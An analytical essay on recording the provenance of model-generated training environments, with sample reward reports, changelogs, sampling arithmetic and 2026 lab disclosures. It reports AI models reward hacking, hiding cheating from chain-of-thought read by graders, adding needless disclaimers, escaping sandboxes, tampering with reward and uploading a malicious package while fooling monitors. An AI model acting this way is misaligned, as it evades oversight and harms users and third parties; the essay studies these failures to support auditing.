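Staff at the shop company chose the generator, the judge and the rules that connect them, while models produced the 200,000 environments and their rubrics. A record of the run could follow the same division. Staff would write a reward report about the generator and the judge, because they can explain those choices. The training software would write a *provenance record* for each environment, a short machine-readable entry with the prompt, rubric and versions behind it. Gilbert and colleagues did not propose this arrangement, but it keeps most of the fields of their reward reports and changes only what staff describe in them.

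### The report on the generator and the judge

| Field | Generator | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Produce more varied shop requests than staff could write | Decide whether the agent resolved the request correctly |
| Prompts | Full text of each version, with dates | Full text of the instructions, with dates |
| Filters | Discard programs that crash and, from 3 July, tasks the agent always solves | Discard scores that come without a reason |
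| Versions | Four | Two |
| What the model could see | The difficulty level, which depends on the agent's success rate | The conversation and the final database, but not the agent's reasoning |
| Rejected alternatives | Buying tasks from a vendor | Scoring with code alone |

For the generator, the row on what the model could see covers the loop in which the agent's success changes its next tasks. What the judge could see affects whether people can still trust what the agent writes about its plans. Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act, and staff read it to see whether a model intends to cheat. If the judge reads it too, training rewards reasoning that the judge scores highly, and a model that cheats may learn to leave the cheating out of its reasoning.

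Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to the OpenAI guidelines summarized in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Anthropic already had this policy, but in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) it admits that a fraction of its training runs had used the chain of thought by accident, because of several misconfigurations. If Anthropic's designers had filled in the table above before they found the error, they would have wrongly written that the judge couldn't see the reasoning. The lower-level record has to come from the software that sends the text to the judge, so that it shows what the judge actually received.

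Staff can also list the alternatives they rejected, which nobody could do for each of 200,000 rubrics. For example, the company might explain that it rejected scoring with code alone because Wang and colleagues got better results by combining code with a judge. Their tasks differed from the company's, but a later reader could check the reason.

### One changelog entry and one provenance record

The company replaced its judge on 27 June. If staff had written an entry that day, it might look like this:

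| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 27 June, before round 310 |
| Change | Judge 2 replaces judge 1, with the same instructions |
| What prompted it | The supplier will withdraw judge 1 on 30 June |
| Expectation | Average scores for the same attempts will differ by no more than 0.02 |
| Check | Both judges scored 1,000 attempts from 26 June. Judge 1 averaged 0.62 and judge 2 averaged 0.70 |
| Finding | Staff read 100 of the attempts. Judge 2 gives extra credit for confident replies |
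| Rejected alternative | Subtract 0.08 from every new score |
| Decision | Use judge 2, treat 0.70 as the new starting point, and hold the difficulty level where it is |
| Next step | Rewrite the judge's instructions if confident wrong replies still score well on 30 June |

The rejected alternative shows why reasons are worth recording. Subtracting 0.08 from judge 2's scores would make the reward curve look continuous but leave the bias in place. If judge 2 gives 0.75 to a confident wrong reply and 0.65 to a cautious correct one, the corrected scores are 0.67 and 0.57, so training still favors the wrong reply. The difficulty level stays fixed so that the inflated scores don't lead to harder tasks.

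The provenance record for one environment from the next day could be just as short:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Environment | Number 131,004, a shop program |
| Created | 28 June, for round 325 |
| Generator | Version 3 |
| Prompt | Refund dispute, template 14, difficulty 61 |
| Seed | 48213 |
| Filter result | Passed: the program ran, and a test script completed the task |
| Rubric | Refund equals the price paid (0.5), order marked as returned (0.3), polite confirmation (0.2) |
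| Judge | Judge 2, which received the conversation and the final database |
| Attempts | 8, with an average reward of 0.75 |
| Human review | None |

The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. With the same model, prompt and seed, the company might be able to reproduce the shop, but suppliers change and withdraw their models, so it should also save the shop's program. For a simulated shop it would save the transcript, and for a session in the learned world model it would save the version of the weights, the starting point and the clicks.

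The rubric in this record has no criterion for whether the order belongs to the customer. Suppose a reviewer notices this on 10 July. A search of the saved rubrics might find the same gap in 1,900 refund tasks, all from version 3 of the generator, introduced on 22 June. The company could then restore a copy of the agent from 21 June, or repair the rubrics and check whether the agent has stopped asking who placed the order. Without the records, the company would know that one rubric was bad but have little idea how many others were.

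In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview, resumed from a saved earlier copy and changed the environments. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had picked up this habit from environments whose prompts did mention one. It was also adding too many disclaimers to its answers to satisfy a reward for honesty. A searchable record of prompts would make it easier to find which environments to change.

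The same records help when the generator is at fault. OpenAI wants developers to be able to identify every downstream use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The report's examples of such uses are data generation and grading. For the shop company, that would mean finding every environment the faulty model wrote and every attempt it scored.

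Existing practice covers parts of this. Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of reinforcement learning environments, puts a version number in each environment's name. CartPole-v0, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, lasts at most 200 steps, while CartPole-v1 lasts at most 500. The numbers help researchers avoid comparing scores across versions, but they don't show what changed. This works for a few hundred environments that people maintain. When a model generates the environments, each may exist in only one version, so the generator's version number is the one that matters.

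Public collections of generated tasks can already include much of the lower level. SWE-smith's public files were enough for Rajan to find wrong fixes that had passed the tests. To trace those errors to a cause, an auditor would also need to know which model and prompt produced each task.

### What a reviewed sample can show

Staff can't read 200,000 environments, but they can read a random sample. If a share p of the environments has a certain defect, each random check misses it with probability 1 − p, and n checks all miss it with probability:

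(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case, the chance of finding none, (1 − p)^n, must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n must be at least about 3/p.

| Share with the defect | Checks needed | One reviewer's time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 hours |
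| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |

Five hundred hours is about three months' work for one person, which a company could afford for an important run. If the 3,000 checks find nothing, staff can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one environment in a thousand has the defect, but that could still leave almost 200 environments with it.

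It is unclear how much harm 200 bad environments could do. Anthropic deliberately trained a model from its Opus line on 80 real training environments that earlier models had exploited or that its reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the closed-off computer in which a model works), attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that exploitable environments can do serious damage. But another language model simulated the results of the model's actions, and the model trained only on bad environments, so the comparison doesn't show what 80 of them would do in a mixture of thousands.

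Staff can find some defects with fewer checks if they sample each kind of environment separately. Sessions in the learned world model are a tenth of the run. If 3 percent of them have a checkout button that disappears, the defect affects 0.3 percent of all environments, and staff would need about 1,000 checks across the whole run to be likely to find it. They would need about 100 if they sampled only the learned world model's sessions. The provenance records let the company draw separate samples for each kind of environment and each version of the generator. Checking 300 environments from each of the four versions would take 200 hours.

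### Defects that reviewers can't recognize

The formula assumes that a reviewer who opens a defective environment notices the defect. If reviewers notice it only a fraction d of the time, the chance of missing it in n checks becomes:

(1 − p × d)ⁿ

If reviewers notice a defect with probability d, the number of checks needed rises to about 3/(p × d), where p is the share of environments with the defect. For a defect in one environment in a thousand, that means 6,000 checks if reviewers notice it half the time and 30,000 if they notice it one time in ten. If d is zero, they will miss it however many environments they read. For example, a rubric with sensible criteria for the amount, the status and the tone but none for ownership looks complete, and a reviewer who doesn't think of ownership will approve it every time.

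The company can estimate d by planting shops with known defects in the sample. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted shops, d is about 0.6, and they need 5,000 checks instead of 3,000. The estimate covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

Some defects are visible only across a collection of environments. A shop that refuses refunds over $100 is believable, and a reviewer should pass it. But if every shop from the newest generator has that policy, the agent learns to refuse large refunds everywhere. Staff could find this by counting policies across the whole collection, but not by reading a few shops more closely.

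Anthropic's experience suggests that recognizing a defect and acting on it can be harder than finding it. During a review in April 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. At that rate, 29 random checks would probably have turned up at least one flawed environment, if the reviewers recognized it. The company already ran automated reviews of all its environments, but people had to judge each flag, and they fell behind as the number of environments grew. They also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left the flawed environments in training.

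A model can read every environment, which removes the sampling problem and leaves d as the only limit. Anthropic has done something similar with transcripts. After several of its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. But an earlier search by an AI agent, covering about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic found that set while gathering material for METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models.

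These tests also show why a provenance record should contain test results rather than intended settings. All four prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left access open. If the software had copied the intended setting into the record, the record would have been wrong in these cases. A useful entry would give the result and time of a test connection to an outside address.

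### Triggers for a run in progress

During training, most revisions would have to come from update triggers. These would suit the shop run:

| Trigger | Example threshold | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version | Any change of model, instructions or settings | Both judges score the same 1,000 attempts before the switch |
| New generator version | Any change of model, prompt or filter | Staff check 300 environments before the agent trains on any |
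| Shift in rewards | The share of attempts with full marks doubles in a day | Staff read 50 of the new full-mark attempts |
| Two judges drift apart | The gap between the training judge and a second judge grows by 0.05 in a week | Training stops until somebody explains the gap |
| Dismissed flags | A second reviewer overturns more than one dismissal in 20 | Staff reopen all the dismissed flags |

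The thresholds are illustrative, and a company would have to adjust them to its own data. The reward trigger uses the spread of scores because an average can hide a change. Suppose that on Monday 100 attempts all score close to 0.6. On Tuesday, 40 score 1.0, which is full marks, and the other 60 score about 0.33. The average is still 0.6, but the spread is wider. The model may have learned the task or found a loophole, and staff can tell which only by reading the attempts.

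With too many triggers, staff will get so many false alarms that they are likely to start dismissing real ones, much as Anthropic's reviewers did. If the company runs ten automatic checks after each of the 500 training rounds, and each check goes off by chance 1 percent of the time, staff will get about 50 false alarms in six weeks, more than one a day.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In the shop run, the generator would produce about 200 environments in that hour. OpenAI built the system to catch dangerous actions such as unauthorized access, which justify the short deadlines and an estimated 20 percent more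 computing for the activity it monitors. A biased judge does its damage over days, so a daily check for bias would probably be enough.

### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's August post reads in places like a late changelog. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, although it does not say how many were written by models. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the system and the review process, made rewards and environments conform to an agreed specification, and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before entering another run. After the security incidents came to light in July, it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks, until it had a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. Some were still waiting for manual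 review at the end of August.

Outsiders learned about the February rollback six months after it happened. In its post, Anthropic gave its reasons for each step and admitted mistakes, which is more than most release notes contain. It did not publish the specification, the number of environments, or a breakdown of the faults it had flagged. The post shows that a laboratory can keep records detailed enough to freeze, certify and reinstate individual environments, but outsiders can't use it to check the work.

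On 29 September, OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", which describes what it wants in place before training begins. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists the document as initial guidelines. Safety cases come from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to reinforcement learning itself. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines don't cover a model's later use inside or outside the company.

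Several of the recommendations would produce the records discussed here. They include having agents and people review the training data, adjusting graders to penalize attempts to exploit a test, and storing agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them. IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) lists audits, the ability to roll back, and "dissents (pre-mortems)" among the operational practices. In a pre-mortem, people write down before a project starts how it might fail. For the shop run, somebody might have written on 31 May that a new judge could inflate the scores, and whoever wrote the 27 June entry would then have had a prediction to address.

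The guidelines also let some reviewers reject the document, which reward reports never did. IT之家 reports that several senior managers should review each safety case and that each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. But all these managers work for the company, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it is still working toward.

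In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the "enumeration pattern", apparently meaning that a list of risks covers only those somebody thought to include. Reviewers have the same difficulty with defects they can't recognize.

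It isn't clear how quickly the guidelines took effect. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company restarted reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October, two days after publishing the guidelines. It had stopped because an internal model had briefly reached the internet through a misconfiguration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to release. The company has not said how many safety cases it has written or whether anyone has used a veto.

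Three US government agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for incidents during training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers to preserve model weights and training environments to the extent that an investigation needs them. To preserve an environment that a language model simulates, a developer would have to save the transcripts and the simulator's version during training.

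### Reports that models draft

A company that generates environments with models doesn't need models to write most of the provenance record, since ordinary software can copy a version number or a seed more reliably than a language model can describe one. A model would be more useful for writing summaries, for example of what 1,900 faulty rubrics have in common, or a first draft of the upper-level report.

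There is only indirect evidence of how accurate such drafts would be, from models that reviewed transcripts or justified rubrics. Anthropic gave the transcript of its most serious incident to new monitors that read a model's chain of thought. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. This reasoning led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was taking place, although they caught the other main incidents. A model summarizing the same transcript for a report could easily make the same mistake.

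People at Anthropic made a related mistake. On 30 July, the company explained the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After testing how Claude responded to changed evidence, the company concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Qin and colleagues' ivermectin rubric also suggests that a model's explanations can be unreliable, since a model gave a confident but mistaken reason for a bad criterion.

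Models could sensibly draft statements that somebody can check against the provenance records, such as "Judge 2 scored every attempt from round 310." A statement like "The team expected scores to stay level" can't be checked unless a person wrote the expectation down beforehand, and a model that fills the gap afterwards will probably produce something plausible, whether or not it is true. Gebru and colleagues' argument for answering by hand still holds for the few pages on the generator and the judge. Each field should also record whether a person or a model wrote it.

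### Extend the report, replace it, or doubt both?

Many engineers would say that the machine records are enough, because they are complete and take almost no staff time, while a written report goes out of date and may never have been accurate. The chain-of-thought leak at Anthropic supports this view, because a report would have repeated the designers' false belief, while a log of what the judge received could have exposed it. The people who train models also need these records, so the records are more likely to be kept than a report written for an outside reader who did not request it.

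But a log doesn't record what the team expected. The shop company's records would show judge 1 on 26 June, judge 2 on 27 June and a higher average reward, which would all fit the claim that the agent had improved. Only a note that the team expected no change, together with the check in which both judges scored the same attempts, shows that the rise was an error. Somebody also has to decide to ask whether the rise was real, and having 200,000 log entries doesn't make that decision easier.

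The stronger objection is that neither document controls anything. Anthropic has had tools for monitoring its training environments since Claude Sonnet 3.7, and by 2026 it had an automated review of all of them, but flawed environments still got through. Even with full access to its own data and models, it couldn't find a single cause for the biased reasoning in its security incidents. A company can also keep excellent records of a run that it should have stopped. When the same company writes the record, reads it and decides what to publish, outsiders have little reason to trust the result.

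These points count against treating documentation as a safeguard in its own right, but less against keeping it. Anthropic could discard three days of training in February because it had noticed a specific habit and had an earlier copy to return to. In the hypothetical rubric fault, provenance records let the company find the 1,900 affected tasks and leave the other 198,100 alone. The best case is therefore for adding a lower level of machine records to the report, and claiming only that the two together help people investigate and undo a mistake they have already noticed.

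It will soon be clearer whether outsiders can use such records. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to relevant training data and records of training interventions. Among other things, Apollo will test the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and it will publish a report on the results. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. If Apollo can't reach a verdict even with that access, the skeptics will have a much stronger argument.
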